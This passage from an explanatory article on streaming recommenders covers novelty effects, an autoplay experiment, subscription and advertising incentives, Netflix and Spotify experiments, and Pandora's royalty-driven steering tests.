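Even a recommender with a perfect model of the curve can go wrong here if it doesn't wait long enough. Suppose a listener gets 4 points of enjoyment from every song in a familiar style. An unfamiliar style would give her 1 for the first song, 2 for the second, 5 for the third, and 7 for each of the next two. After two songs, the familiar style leads by 8 to 3, and a recommender that stopped testing then would drop the new one. After five, the new style leads by 22 to 20. Knight writes that platforms generally run tests for weeks or months, while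 people may take years to develop a taste for a genre.

A different mistake comes from treating engagement as a measure of quality. If a service plays a listener the same kind of song until she is sick of it, she plays it less, and the service concludes that such songs wear out quickly. This prediction is accurate only because the service keeps overplaying them. Knight calls this a self-confirming equilibrium. The service never stops recommending the songs long enough to discover that she would enjoy them again after a break.

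*Recommendation algorithms might be making your entertainment boring, new research suggests* (Dolan, 2026) reports that Knight ran 1,000 simulated trials to check the mathematics. In these trials, the recommender that wrongly treated familiarity as quality eventually stopped recommending new items. In one pattern, which Knight calls straddling, it alternated between a good item that it showed too often and a poor one that it showed just often enough to confirm that it was poor.

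Moderate prediction errors made the simulated listeners better off over time by reducing recommendations of overplayed favourites and adding a few more of unfamiliar styles. Large errors made them worse off. A service could get the same benefit without aiming for bad predictions by deliberately setting aside some recommendations for unfamiliar titles, as Salvador (2026) points out in *Highly accurate streaming recommendations can still leave users bored*.

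Some evidence for the inverted U comes from music. *Discovery Dynamics* (2022) found that people became more likely to listen to a newly released song over their first few exposures to it, then gradually less likely. For classic albums, which many listeners presumably knew already, the likelihood only declined slowly. *Ex2Vec* (2023) reports the same rise and fall for new songs.

These studies cover repeated plays of single songs. Knight's argument concerns whole genres over years, and no one has shown that the curve looks the same on that scale. Applying it to video also requires assuming that people tire of a genre or a franchise, since they seldom watch a film five times. Knight's main example, a recommender that drops early hip-hop because disco fans don't take to it, is a thought experiment. The model includes no data on real subscribers, so it can't show whether overfamiliar recommendations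 have made Netflix or Spotify worse.

### Switching off autoplay

In *Don't Let Netflix Drive the Bus* (2023), Schaffner, Stefanescu and colleagues at the University of Chicago interviewed 20 regular Netflix users about how much control they felt they had over their viewing. The researchers took each person through a typical session, from their mood beforehand to how they felt afterwards, and showed them screenshots of the homepage.

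Many participants watched alone to improve their mood, and often willingly let Netflix make some of the decisions. They also described watching more than they had planned. They blamed autoplay, which starts the next episode after a five-second countdown, and the lack of a natural stopping point. The homepage influenced what they chose, but they weren't always happy about that and preferred suggestions from friends and family. In a university article about the study, Redenbaugh (2022) quotes one participant on autoplay: "I really do feel like I have to race to turn it off." Others liked the convenience of autoplay, and many had not known they could disable it.

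Twenty interviews can show that these experiences occur, but not how common they are or how much extra viewing results. Schaffner then led *An Experimental Study Of Netflix Use and the Effects of Autoplay* (2024), which measured viewing. The researchers recruited American adults who watched Netflix at least three times a week and had never turned autoplay off. They randomly assigned 38 people to switch it off and 38 to leave it on, and checked the setting with a browser extension for 10 to 17 days. Participants then requested their viewing records from Netflix so the researchers could compare the study period with the previous six months.

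People who switched autoplay off watched 21 fewer minutes a day on average, and their sessions were 17 minutes shorter. They took about 24 seconds longer between episodes. Longer pauses alone would lengthen a session, so people must have been stopping sooner. They did not wait any longer before their next session.

In the two-selves model, autoplay raises *p* because it gives the reflective self less chance to step in. A short pause should make little difference to someone who still wants another episode but a large difference to someone continuing on impulse. On that reading, people were better off without most of the 21 minutes of viewing. But having to reach for the remote might put off a tired person who would have enjoyed the next episode, and some of the lost viewing may have been episodes that played while the viewer was asleep.

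The experiment does not show how much of the lost viewing people would have valued. Beforehand, participants generally felt in control of their time on Netflix. In surveys, they were divided over whether autoplay's drawbacks outweighed its benefits, but they answered without knowing the study's findings. The sample was small, and because the study lasted about two weeks, it is unclear whether people would have gone back to their old habits. Participants also shared their accounts with about two other people on average, so the records may include viewing by people who had not agreed to change anything.

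### Whether badly served subscribers leave

Much of this conflicts with Gomez-Uribe and Hunt's 2015 argument that Netflix has to serve its members well to keep its revenue, because they can cancel whenever they like. The two-selves model gives their argument some support. People watch a sixth episode on impulse, but they are more likely to be thinking clearly when they decide whether to keep paying. Retention should therefore be a better guide to their interests than hours watched.

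But the threat of cancellation only sets a minimum for how well a platform must serve its viewers. Suppose a month of Netflix is worth $25 to a subscriber on reflection and costs her $15. If a change to the recommender cuts its value to $18, she is $7 worse off but still has no reason to leave. In the model, too, the most engaging content leaves the viewer just short of quitting.

Subscribers value the service differently, and some are always close to leaving. If a subscription costs $15, a change that makes it worth $7 less to everyone would drive away anyone who had valued it at less than $22, and the company would notice. A company that monitors cancellations therefore has a strong reason to please subscribers who are close to leaving, and much less reason to please someone who would pay twice the price. If those two groups want different things from the homepage, a company that aims for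 retention will favour the people who value the service least.

**Inertia** lowers the minimum further. Suppose subscribers consider cancelling only once every ten months on average. A service that was no longer worth its price would then lose only about a tenth of its dissatisfied subscribers each month, and might take most of a year to lose more than half of them. Anthony Cross argues in the *Journal of Aesthetics and Art Criticism* that recommenders also reshape people's tastes in ways that tie them to the platform. If so, a subscriber might stay because the recommendations had changed her tastes to match what the service offers. Cross's argument is philosophical and would be hard to test, because a service that predicted her existing tastes well would also be hard to leave.

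**Limited competition** has a similar effect. Someone who dislikes Netflix's recommendations cannot get the same catalogue from a service with better ones. If she cancels, she loses access to any series she is halfway through. She may therefore stay subscribed for the catalogue despite the poor recommendations.

More competition would raise the minimum, but it might not fix the recommendations. *How Does Competition Affect Exploration vs. Exploitation?* (Cao, Ma and colleagues, 2022) models people who use several services at once. Services compete for these viewers' time each evening as well as their monthly payments. A service that suggests something unfamiliar that the viewer dislikes could lose that evening's viewing to a rival, so it has a reason to stick with safe choices.

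In a shared household, the person who watches may not be the person who pays. Suppose a subscription costs $15 a month and is worth $12 to a mother, $6 to her partner and $2 to their son. If she decides for all three, the service could become worthless to the son and still be worth $18 to the family, more than it costs. He might spend every evening watching things he regrets, but he has no subscription to cancel. A parent who noticed might cancel for his sake, so the possibility of cancellation still gives him some protection, though less than it gives a viewer who pays.

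Cancelling doesn't always mean a service has failed someone, either. Suppose Netflix filled its homepage with the documentaries people say they ought to watch, and more of them cancelled. Some might have been wrong about wanting documentaries. Others might have wanted to watch less television, and a less gripping homepage helped them do it. Measured by retention, both groups would be failures, although the second group got what they wanted.

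The subscription argument is therefore strongest when recommendations are bad enough that people notice and blame the service. It is much weaker when the harm is a regretted half-hour each evening, a film that someone would have loved but never saw, or tastes that narrow over several years. In the University of Chicago interviews, Schaffner and colleagues found the same loss of control on Netflix that earlier researchers had found on YouTube, which relies mainly on advertising. Charging subscribers had not removed the problem, at least for the people they interviewed.

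### What advertising adds

Netflix makes money from an extra hour of viewing on its ad-supported plan whether or not the subscriber is glad to have watched. On its other plans, it gains only if the extra hour makes the subscriber more likely to stay.

The extra 21 minutes of viewing a day in the autoplay experiment comes to about 10.5 hours a month. Suppose, using invented figures, that a service earns 10 cents an hour from adverts and loses $200 in future revenue when a subscriber leaves. Autoplay would then bring in an extra $1.05 a month from each subscriber on the advertising plan, and it would make money as long as it drove away fewer than about one in 190 of them each month. On the plan without adverts, the extra viewing would bring in nothing, so autoplay would lose money if it drove anyone away.

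*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2021) uses an example recommender to illustrate how pursuing advertising revenue can help people at first and harm them later. The designers care about four things: advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. The overall benefit is the sum of the four, but attention and screen space are limited, so the squares of the four amounts can add up to no more than 100. Revenue is easy to measure, engagement quality and diversity are hard, and well-being is extremely hard. The designers have the system optimise only revenue and engagement quality.

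If the page starts with 7.1 each for diversity and well-being and zero for revenue and engagement quality, the total is about 14. Moving towards revenue and engagement quality raises the total to 20, when all four are at 5. If the system continues until revenue and engagement quality are at 7.1 each and the other two are at zero, the total falls back to about 14. The measure the system is optimising rises throughout, so early gains from optimising for adverts are no evidence that further gains will benefit viewers.

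People on the cheaper advertising plan still pay a fee and can cancel, so the subscription argument partly applies to them. Advertising brings in only a small share of Netflix's total revenue, but many subscribers see no adverts. Adverts make up a larger share of what Netflix earns from those who do, so it has a stronger incentive to keep them watching.

If Netflix trains a single recommender for everyone and rewards it partly for advertising revenue, the effect could also reach the homepages of people who pay to avoid adverts. Netflix doesn't publish the weights in its rewards, so outsiders can't tell whether an hour on the advertising plan counts for more than an hour on any other plan.

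## What experiments on Netflix and Spotify have measured

A subscriber who plays the first film on her Netflix homepage might have found and played it anyway. Netflix tries to show each title to the people most likely to want it, so counting the plays that start from recommendations overstates the recommender's effect. Researchers at Netflix and Spotify have tried to separate that effect from people's existing tastes, using statistical models and experiments on millions of subscribers. Their results are the strongest evidence that personalisation helps people find things to watch and hear, although most of that evidence comes from the companies themselves.

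### Estimating what recommendations add

Zielnicki and colleagues estimated the 16% loss from random recommendations with a model of how a viewer chooses what to watch on a given day. In the model, every title has an appeal to every viewer:

**appeal = fit to the viewer's current taste + recommendation bonus + a random element**

The bonus depends on the title and on where it appears: on the billboard, among the first five titles of the first five rows, or in the wider block of ten by ten. The viewer plays the most appealing title, or does something else if nothing appeals enough. Writing *v* for the fit plus the bonus, the chance of playing a particular title is

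**chance of a play = *e*ᵛ / (1 + the sum of *e*ᵛ over all titles)**

where the 1 stands for doing something else. Suppose there are only two titles, each with an *e*ᵛ of 0.1. Each has an 8.3% chance of a play. If a recommendation triples the first title's *e*ᵛ to 0.3, its chance rises to 21.4%, and the second title's falls to 7.1%. About nine-tenths of the first title's gain comes from people who would otherwise have watched nothing, and the rest comes from the other title.

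The researchers estimated the bonus from the viewing data of two million American subscribers over 35 days in early 2025. Netflix adds some random variation to its recommendations to learn from the results, so two people with similar histories can see different pages. The researchers treated those differences as random. If Netflix had chosen the pages using information the researchers didn't account for, their estimate of the bonus would include some of the effect of viewers' own taste.

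The researchers checked for this in a five-week randomised experiment with eight groups of about a million subscribers each. In each group, Netflix showed more titles from one category, such as films or scripted programmes, in place of a random selection of other titles. The researchers then measured which titles gained the plays that the demoted titles lost. If the demoted titles lost 100 plays and a comedy gained four, the comedy's diversion ratio was 4%. The model's predicted ratios had a correlation of 0.86 with the measured ones and explained 73% of their variation. This is good evidence that the model can predict what people watch when the page changes, though Netflix never showed anyone the fully random page used in the simulation.

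The simulations replaced the current recommender with three simpler ones:

| Replacement | Change in the chance of a play on a given day | Change in the concentration of viewing |
|---|---|---|
| Random titles | −16% | −2.5% |
| The most popular titles, the same for everyone | −12% | +42.5% |
| Matrix factorisation | −4% | +37.5% |

The last column shows the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, the sum of the squares of each title's share of viewing, which rises when a few titles account for most viewing. Recommending a list of hits recovers only a quarter of the engagement lost by recommending titles at random. Matrix factorisation recovers three-quarters, which suggests that the methods of a decade ago could already provide most of the benefit, but it leaves viewing much more concentrated.

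These percentages could be too high or too low. The researchers used a basic, untuned version of matrix factorisation, and a better version might have lost less than 4%. On the other hand, the bonus reflects people's trust in today's recommendations. They would probably stop following random ones after a few bad suggestions, and the loss would then exceed 16%.

### Selection, exposure and targeting

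Someone to whom Netflix recommends a title is far more likely to play it than an average viewer who gets no such recommendation. Zielnicki and colleagues split this difference into three parts. An example with invented figures comes close to their split, for a title that responds to recommendation less than most:

| Plays per 10,000 viewers in a day | Without a recommendation | With a recommendation |
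|---|---|---|
| Average viewers | 10 | 18 |
| Viewers Netflix picks out for this title | 72 | 130 |

The full difference is 120 plays, from 10 to 130. Selection accounts for 62 of these, or 51.3% of the difference in the published estimates, because Netflix picked people who were already keener on the title. Exposure, meaning what a recommendation would add among average viewers, accounts for another eight (6.8%). Targeting accounts for the remaining 50 (41.9%), because a recommendation adds 58 plays among the chosen viewers and only eight among average ones.

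A prominent position matters even though the figure for exposure is small. In the example, 58 of the 130 plays among the chosen viewers would not happen without the recommendation. The model gives every viewer the same bonus for a given title, and a recommendation adds more plays among the chosen viewers because they were already closer to playing it. The model therefore cannot show whether some people are more easily swayed than others. A service that gave a good position to a less suitable title would still gain plays for it, but fewer than for a suitable one.

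Titles of middling popularity gain the most from targeting, because almost everyone already knows about the biggest hits and the most obscure titles have too few potential fans to find. Guy Aridor, a marketing professor who worked on the study, argued in Kellogg Insight's *What Lures Netflix Viewers?* (2026) that a service can succeed with a large catalogue only if it shows each title to the right people. The same model can estimate how much viewing Netflix would lose if it dropped a title, after allowing for what people would watch instead. Netflix keeps those estimates confidential. They would help the company decide what to license, and they are similar to the commercial value in the formula for *w*.

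The bonus combines several possible effects of a recommendation, which might tell someone that a film exists, suggest that she would like it, or save her the trouble of looking further. Aridor, Kluver and colleagues (2022) tried to separate these effects in *The Economics of Recommender Systems*, using MovieLens, a film recommendation site run by a research group at the University of Minnesota. They randomised which films the site recommended to each person and asked people what they expected of films they had not seen. Recommending a film increased viewing more than making people aware of it did. Recommendations also changed people's expectations, most of all for films they were unsure about, and those expectations helped explain what they watched.

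This is useful evidence from outside the streaming companies that recommendations can inform people. It also implies that recommendations work partly because people believe them. If a service recommended a film for commercial reasons, viewers who took the recommendation as a sign of quality would be mistaken.

### A frozen recommender against an updated one

The second Netflix study compared two real versions of the recommender. For 60 days from February to April 2025, Netflix kept one group of subscribers on the system as it stood at the start and gave another group every improvement its engineers released. Aridor and colleagues analysed the results for 8,559,252 subscribers. The improvements included new model designs, better data about titles, specialised rankers for parts of the app, and the changes to the reward weights described earlier.

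| Measure | Change with the updated recommender |
|---|---|
| Hours viewed | +0.37% |
| Plays, counting each episode | +0.62% |
| Different titles played | +1.2% |
| Days with at least one play | +0.21% |
| Plays per visit | +0.47% |

For someone who watches two hours a day, a 0.37% increase is about 27 seconds. Across all of Netflix's subscribers, it would add up to nearly two million hours a day. Aridor and colleagues compare the 0.21% rise in days with a play to the 4% that the first study attributes to all advances since matrix factorisation. On that comparison, two months of work achieved about a twentieth of a decade's gain. Netflix had tested each change separately before combining them, so engagement was likely to rise. The experiment is more useful for showing how much it rose and which titles benefited.

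Aridor and colleagues call the most-played 5% of titles superstars, the next 45% the middle tail, and the bottom half the long tail. The updated recommender showed people fewer superstars and more of the middle tail, and their plays shifted the same way. The long tail barely changed. The concentration index fell by 5.7% for recommendations but by only 1.2% for plays, perhaps because people can still search for a hit that no longer appears on their homepage.

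*The habits of Netflix's users* (McMahon, 2022) suggested that Netflix wants viewing to concentrate on a few big hits, but its only data for the streaming period were the company's public top-ten lists, which leave out nearly the whole catalogue. The experiment suggests the opposite, at least for technical improvements to the recommender in 2025. Netflix could still favour hits in its marketing, which the experiment did not vary.

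### Why a recommender falls back on hits

To explain the shift, Aridor and colleagues built a model of popularity bias in which the recommender has no commercial motive at all. A title's value to a viewer is its average appeal plus however much better or worse it suits that person. The recommender knows the average but has only a noisy signal of the personal part, so it discounts the signal:

**estimated value = average appeal + *g* × personal signal**, where ***g* = *a* / (1 + *a*)**

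Here *a* measures how much people's tastes vary relative to the noise in the signal. It rises as a title collects more viewing data and as the algorithm gets better at using it. The value of *g* ranges from 0, when there is no useful evidence and everyone gets the most popular title, to 1, when the evidence is perfect.

Suppose a hit has an average appeal of 6, and the signal suggests that a certain viewer's taste for it is about average. Two other titles seem to suit her better, as these invented figures show:

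| | Average appeal | Personal signal | *a* | Estimated value | Estimated value if *a* doubles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hit | 6 | 0 | 10 | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| Middle-tail drama | 4 | 5 | 0.5 | 5.7 | 6.5 |
| Niche documentary | 1 | 9 | 0.1 | 1.8 | 2.5 |

If the signals are right, the drama is worth 9 to her and the documentary 10. The current recommender picks the hit because it has too little evidence for the drama or the documentary. When an improvement doubles *a* for every title, the drama overtakes the hit, but the documentary is still far behind. The documentary has so little data that the doubling makes hardly any difference, and far fewer people would like it best anyway.

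The discount guards against lucky early signals, but the resulting page favours hits over titles that some viewers would prefer. If the hits were the service's own productions, the service would appear to be self-preferencing even though *w* was zero. Better algorithms would reduce this bias, so an outsider with access to both the old and improved versions of the recommender would have one way to tell it from a commercial weight.

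The model predicts the largest gains for the middle tail only when a recommender is at an intermediate stage of development. A very crude recommender would first have to identify who likes the hits, and a nearly perfect one would have only the niche fans left to identify. Aridor and colleagues argue that Netflix is in between. Their results fit that argument, but they assumed the pattern in their main model, so the experiment supports their explanation without ruling out others.

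### More liked titles, but a smaller share

Aridor and colleagues measured match quality, meaning how well a played title suits the viewer, because more plays would not help viewers much if the extra titles were poor. Their first measure was whether someone watched a title for at least 15, 30 or 45 minutes on the first day, or to the end if it was shorter. They call this completing a title, although one episode of a ten-hour series could be enough. The second measure was whether people gave a thumbs-up when Netflix asked for a rating.

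Subscribers with the updated recommender completed 1.3% more titles and gave 0.57% more positive ratings. But among titles that people watched long enough to be asked for a rating, the share that got a thumbs-up fell slightly. The share of titles that people watched for at least 30 minutes also fell slightly. The other measures of average quality showed no clear change, including the share of titles with a thumbs-down and the ratio of positive to negative ratings.

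Both results can hold because subscribers also tried more titles. Suppose Netflix asked a group of subscribers to rate every title they tried. With the frozen recommender, they tried 1,000 titles and gave 700 a thumbs-up. If they tried 1.2% more titles with the updated recommender and liked 0.57% more, they would have tried 1,012 and liked 704. The share they liked would have fallen from 70% to 69.6% because they liked only four of the 12 additional titles.

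Those eight may be titles that people would never have tried with the old recommender. Aridor and colleagues found that the more titles someone plays, the less well the later ones suit them, so getting people to try one more title will tend to lower the average. But the updated recommender may also have chosen slightly worse titles for plays that would have happened anyway. The researchers calculated the most and the least that the extra plays could have lowered the average, but the range was too wide to show whether the other plays had improved.

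Hours viewed rose less than the number of titles viewed, so people spent about 0.8% less time on each title. This could mean they were finding more titles worth trying, or giving up on more of them.

The rise in plays is not enough to determine whether viewers are better off, because in the same paper's model a recommendation acts as a bonus that affects what people choose without changing what a title is worth to them. Suppose the bonus is 2 and doing something else is worth zero. An improved recommender now offers two viewers a middle-tail drama instead of a hit.

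| | Worth of the hit | Worth of the drama | Choice when the hit has the bonus | Choice when the drama has the bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First viewer | 3 | 4 | Hit | Drama |
| Second viewer | −3 | −1 | Something else | Drama |

The first viewer gains 1 by switching, but the number of plays stays the same. The second viewer adds a play and loses 1, because she would have been better off doing something else. In this model, every additional viewer is like the second one, so the whole rise in the number of people watching comes from people who lose by watching. The benefit comes from people who would have watched something anyway and now watch something better.

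That conclusion depends on what the bonus represents. Aridor and colleagues describe it as a simplified way to model how recommendations make searching easier. If it represents effort the second viewer saves, she gains 1 overall, because the saving of 2 is larger than her loss. If it only reflects the title's position on the screen, the bonus does not benefit her. The experiment cannot distinguish between these two cases, and the paper does not report whether the updated recommender led fewer people to cancel.

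### Variety on Spotify

Researchers have also asked whether personalisation narrows what each person watches or hears. The best-known evidence comes from two Spotify studies published in 2020.

Anderson, Maystre and colleagues (2020), in *Algorithmic Effects on the Diversity of Consumption on Spotify*, analysed about 70 billion plays by more than 100 million listeners in July 2019. They mapped songs so that those often put in the same playlists were close together, then measured how spread out each listener's songs were. Nearly all listeners played a less varied set of songs when Spotify chose than when they chose for themselves. Spotify's choices included playlists compiled by human editors, so the difference was not purely an effect of algorithms. People whose taste had broadened since July 2018 tended to play more from their own collections and less of what Spotify chose.

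Listeners with varied tastes were also more valuable to Spotify. Anderson and colleagues found that, among people who played similar numbers of songs, the most varied listeners were up to 25 percentage points less likely to leave within a year. The most varied listeners on the free service were up to 35 points more likely to start paying. If variety causes people to stay, a recommender that narrows their listening would eventually cost Spotify money. But people who love music may both listen more widely and keep their subscriptions longer, and Anderson and colleagues do not claim to know which explanation is right.

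A one-week experiment covered 540,000 users of Spotify's free service. When Spotify ordered certain playlists by similarity to a listener's taste instead of by popularity, listeners with narrow tastes played 26% more songs and those with varied tastes played 10% more. Skips also rose, by 3% for listeners with narrow tastes and 5% for those with varied tastes.

In *The Engagement-Diversity Connection*, Holtz, Carterette and colleagues (2020) randomly assigned 852,937 paying Spotify subscribers to see one of two versions of a shelf called Podcasts to Try. None of them had played a podcast on Spotify before. One group saw ten podcasts that a model had picked based on their music listening, and the other saw the ten most popular podcasts among people of the same age group, gender and country.

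The personalised shelf increased podcast plays by 28.9%. Few people in either group played any podcasts, so the rise was only about 22 plays per 1,000 people over two weeks. Nearly all of it came from people who would not otherwise have tried podcasts, which suggests that the recommendations helped them find something of interest. Among people who played at least one podcast, the variety of categories each person heard was 11.5% lower with the personalised shelf, while differences between listeners were 6% greater. Most of these effects shrank quickly or disappeared once the experiment ended.

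A recommender can spread viewing across more titles overall, as the Netflix studies found, even if personalisation narrows what each person plays, as Spotify found. With four viewers and four titles, every title gets a quarter of the plays if each viewer watches a different title, and also if every viewer watches all four. The concentration index is 0.25 in both cases, although each viewer in the first case watches only one title. In the podcast experiment, plays were also less concentrated on the top shows with the personalised shelf.

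Zielnicki and colleagues cite the Spotify research on retention as a reason to value the variety that Netflix's recommender produces. In that research, Anderson and colleagues measured variety within each person's listening, whereas the Netflix figures describe how viewing spreads across the catalogue. The 1.2% rise in different titles played is closer to the Spotify measure, but it would count twelve crime dramas the same as twelve films from different genres.

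### Later and independent tests

Since 2020, Spotify has tested recommenders that aim to widen people's listening. *Deploying Semantic ID-based Generative Retrieval for Large-Scale Podcast Discovery at Spotify* (2026) reports a 21-day randomised test in which a generative model suggested extra podcasts for the usual system to rank. Plays outside people's usual habits rose by 5.4%, and among these, plays of shows new to the listener rose by 14.3%, with no fall in overall engagement or satisfaction. The podcast recommender in *Impatient Bandits*, which aims for lasting listening habits, also did substantially better than the existing system in a two-month test on hundreds of millions of people. Personalisation therefore does not have to narrow what people hear if a company gives its recommender a different goal.

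Google's tests on YouTube Music suggest that helping people discover new music takes more than removing popularity bias. *Breaking the Loop* (Ranganathan, Moore and colleagues, 2026) compared six changes to the app's homepage in two-week tests, each on millions of daily visitors. Correcting for the extra attention that songs get from a high position made the page more diverse but did not lead people to discover more music. New songs still had no record of plays on which the model could base a recommendation. Simply boosting recent releases had little lasting effect, because the model kept learning from people's plays and adjusted. The largest gains for new releases came from deliberately promoting songs the model was unsure about, which somewhat reduced engagement or diversity.

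All these researchers worked with or for the companies whose products they tested. University researchers can rarely randomise what a streaming service recommends, so independent work tends to answer slightly different questions. *Streaming Services and the Homogenization of Music Consumption* (2020), published at Tilburg University, examined how people's listening changed when they started using Spotify. They heard a wider range of music and, after allowing for that, their listening became less like other people's, especially among heavy users. This counts against the idea that Spotify pushes everyone towards the same songs, but it reflects the effect of a huge catalogue as well as of recommendations. The MovieLens experiment comes closer to testing video recommendations, but MovieLens is not a streaming service, and the experiment's lead author, Aridor, later co-wrote both Netflix studies.

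### What happens to a commercial weight in these tests

None of these experiments compares a recommender that weighs commercial value with one that does not. The frozen and updated versions of the Netflix recommender presumably followed the same commercial policy, whatever it was. Suppose viewers get a benefit of 100 from the frozen version and 101 from the updated one, and that removing a commercial weight would raise both by 3. The experiment would measure a gain of 1 with or without the weight, so it could not detect the 3 that viewers lose because of the weight.

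The simulations in the first study have the same limitation. They show that Netflix's recommender gets more people to watch something than a random page or a list of hits would. A recommender could do that while ranking some titles higher for the company's benefit, because even a page skewed this way can be far better than a random one. The researchers studied engagement and the spread of viewing, and did not test for such favoritism. Netflix employed or paid everyone who wrote the two papers, and five of the first paper's six authors had a financial stake in the company. These ties may affect which questions the researchers ask and which results the company lets them publish, but they are no reason to reject the measurements.

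*Calibrated Recommendations with Contextual Bandits* (2025) describes a system that Spotify uses to choose the mix of music, podcasts and other content on a page. The system learns from short-term engagement, but the paper proposes that future versions could optimise a combination of long-term satisfaction and "business value". It does not specify how much weight each would get.

Netflix could test for self-preferencing with the method it used to check the choice model. It would show one group fewer of its own productions and more licensed titles with equally high predicted value, then compare completion, ratings and cancellations with a group that kept the usual page. If the first group liked more of what they watched, the usual page was probably serving viewers less well. If there was no difference, Netflix might be giving commercial value no weight, or just enough to decide between titles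 that viewers like about equally. To tell which, researchers would need to check whether originals replaced licensed titles more often than chance would explain.

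## How royalty costs lead music services to favour some tracks

In 2014, Pandora, an American internet radio service, changed how often people heard each record company's songs and measured whether they listened less. This was close to varying a commercial weight, which none of the Netflix and Spotify experiments did. Pandora's results are public because the company submitted them in a legal dispute over what it should pay for each play. A music service can save money every time it plays a cheaper song, unlike a video service with fixed-fee licences.

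### What a service gains by changing the mix

Bourreau and Gaudin (2018), in *Streaming Platform and Strategic Recommendation Bias*, modelled this incentive with one streaming service and two suppliers of music, A and B. Each listener has an ideal mix, in which a share *x* of her listening comes from A and the rest from B. The service recommends a mix with a share *p* from A. The further *p* is from *x*, the less she enjoys it:

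**value to the listener = *v* − *t*(*p* − *x*)²**

Here *v* is the value she places on her ideal mix, and *t* measures how much she minds a departure from it. She pays a flat fee, but the service's royalty bill depends on whose songs she hears. It would pay *r*A if she listened only to A and *r*B if she listened only to B.

Suppose B is the more expensive supplier, with *r*B at 0.5 and *r*A at 0.3, and *t* is 1. Moving the listener's mix towards A by an amount *s* saves the service 0.2*s* in royalties and costs her *s*² in enjoyment. If the service can set a separate fee for each listener, it has to cut hers by *s*² to keep her subscribed. Its profit is highest when

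**shift towards the cheaper supplier = (*r*B − *r*A) / 2*t***

which is 0.10 with these numbers. Someone who would ideally split her time equally between the two suppliers gets 60% A and 40% B. The service saves 0.02 in royalties, gives back 0.01 through the lower fee and keeps the other 0.01. Supplier B loses 0.05 and supplier A gains 0.03. All of that is money moving from one pocket to another, except for the 0.01 of enjoyment, which nobody gets.

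Because the listener's loss depends on the square of the shift, a small shift barely hurts her. A shift of 0.01 saves the service 0.002, while she loses 0.0001. In this model, any difference in royalties therefore makes some steering profitable, however much listeners care about their music. A higher *t* makes the shift smaller but never brings it to zero.

Most services charge everyone the same price, which makes steering more expensive. To keep the listeners whose mix it distorts, the service has to lower the fee for everybody, including fans of A whose listening it can hardly shift any further. Bourreau and Gaudin show that the shift towards A then falls to (*r*B − *r*A)/(*r*B − *r*A + 2*t*), or about 0.091 in the example. The fee is 0.008 lower than it would be with unbiased recommendations, and anyone whose ideal share of A is above 91% hears only A. Fans of A, the cheaper supplier,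 benefit because someone who wanted only A still gets that and pays less.

The discount depends on the generous assumption that listeners know their own ideal mix and how far the recommender departs from it. Bourreau and Gaudin defend this for a mature market in which people have had time to learn. But a listener who cannot tell that the service has replaced a tenth of her music has no reason to expect a lower fee. The service could then keep the whole saving, and would have reason to go beyond 0.10 until she noticed.

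Listeners can also ignore the recommendations. In an extension of the model, finding her own music takes a listener effort worth *e*, and she starts searching if the service shifts her mix by more than the square root of *e*/*t*. If *e* is 0.0025, the limit is 0.05, about half the shift the service would otherwise choose. Spotify's search box therefore gives some protection, at least to people who would use it. Pandora's radio service did not let people pick individual songs, so they had to accept what it played or stop listening.

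### How the threat of steering lowers royalties

So far the royalties in the model have been fixed. If the suppliers set them instead, a service whose recommender serves only the listener makes no profit. The recommender gives each listener their ideal mix regardless of cost, so neither supplier loses plays by charging more, and both raise their royalties to *v*, the most they can charge.

That calculation changes when the service can steer listening. Suppose *t* is 1 and a supplier with half the plays raises its royalty by 0.01. It earns 0.005 more on the plays it keeps, but the service responds by moving about 0.5% of all listening to the other supplier. If the royalty is 1, the supplier loses as much as it gains. More generally, Bourreau and Gaudin find that both suppliers' royalties settle at *t*, as long as *v* is at least *t*. With *t* at 1 and *v* at 1.5, steering lowers royalties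 from 1.5 to 1, and the service keeps 0.5.

At that point both suppliers cost the same, so the service has no reason to favour either, and every listener hears her ideal mix. An auditor would find no bias in the recommendations, even though the service has taken a third of the suppliers' income through its ability to steer listeners. Listeners gain nothing from this, because the fee stays at *v*.

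Carl Shapiro, an economist testifying for Pandora, made much the same argument to the Copyright Royalty Board, the US panel that sets royalty rates for internet radio. The Board's *Determination of Royalty Rates and Terms for Ephemeral Recording and Webcasting* (2016) summarises it using a standard formula in economics, the Lerner equation:

**(price − cost) / price = 1 / elasticity**

Elasticity is how sharply a buyer cuts back when the price rises. If a play costs a label 6 units, perhaps in lost record sales, an elasticity of 2 gives a price of 12. If the elasticity rises to 4 because Pandora can easily replace the label's songs with another label's, the price falls to 8. Shapiro thought that a competitive market might involve "relatively little actual steering", because labels would cut their prices to avoid it.

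### Pandora's deal with Merlin

Pandora has steered listeners toward tracks with lower royalties. In 2014 it signed an agreement with Merlin, a coalition of independent record labels, which accepted lower royalties in return for more plays. According to Audiokorner's *How a licensing deal between Merlin and Pandora cast a tall shadow* (2016), the discount applied to the extra plays, so Merlin's labels could earn more in total while receiving less per play on average.

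Pandora told the Copyright Royalty Board that it was playing Merlin's songs more than the contract required, and gave this as evidence that it was responding to the price. The Board redacted the percentages. Pandora also reported that the extra plays had not increased complaints about song quality. But listeners rarely complain about songs they weren't played, so this mainly shows that the Merlin songs were not noticeably bad.

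The deal also affected labels that had no part in it, because Pandora proposed it to the Board as the best benchmark for the rates that all labels would receive. Critics worried that a discount some labels had accepted in exchange for extra plays would lower the rate even for labels that got no extra plays, and Audiokorner judged that they were right.

### Pandora's steering experiments

For the same proceeding, Pandora tested how listeners would react if it played more or less music from each of the three major record companies, Universal, Sony and Warner. *Written Direct Testimony of Stephan McBride* describes the tests, which McBride helped design as a senior scientist at Pandora. They ran for 13 weeks from June 2014. Pandora randomly assigned people to a control group or to one of 12 other groups, in which it played one major's songs 15% or 30% more or less often than usual. Pandora had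 more than 76 million monthly users, so even the smallest groups, at 5% of registered listeners, were very large.

These are the changes in average hours of listening compared with the control group:

| | 30% fewer plays | 15% fewer plays | 15% more plays | 30% more plays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Universal | −0.378% | −0.164% | 0.000% | −0.124% |
| Sony | −0.199% | +0.008% | −0.030% | −0.260% |
| Warner | −0.119% | +0.091% | −0.011% | −0.022% |

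For someone who listens for an hour a day, the largest fall is about 14 seconds. Only two of the 12 results were statistically significant, those for fewer Universal songs and more Sony songs at the 30% level. With 12 comparisons, a result as strong as Sony's would occur by chance about one time in seven even if steering had no effect. The Universal result is much harder to attribute to chance.

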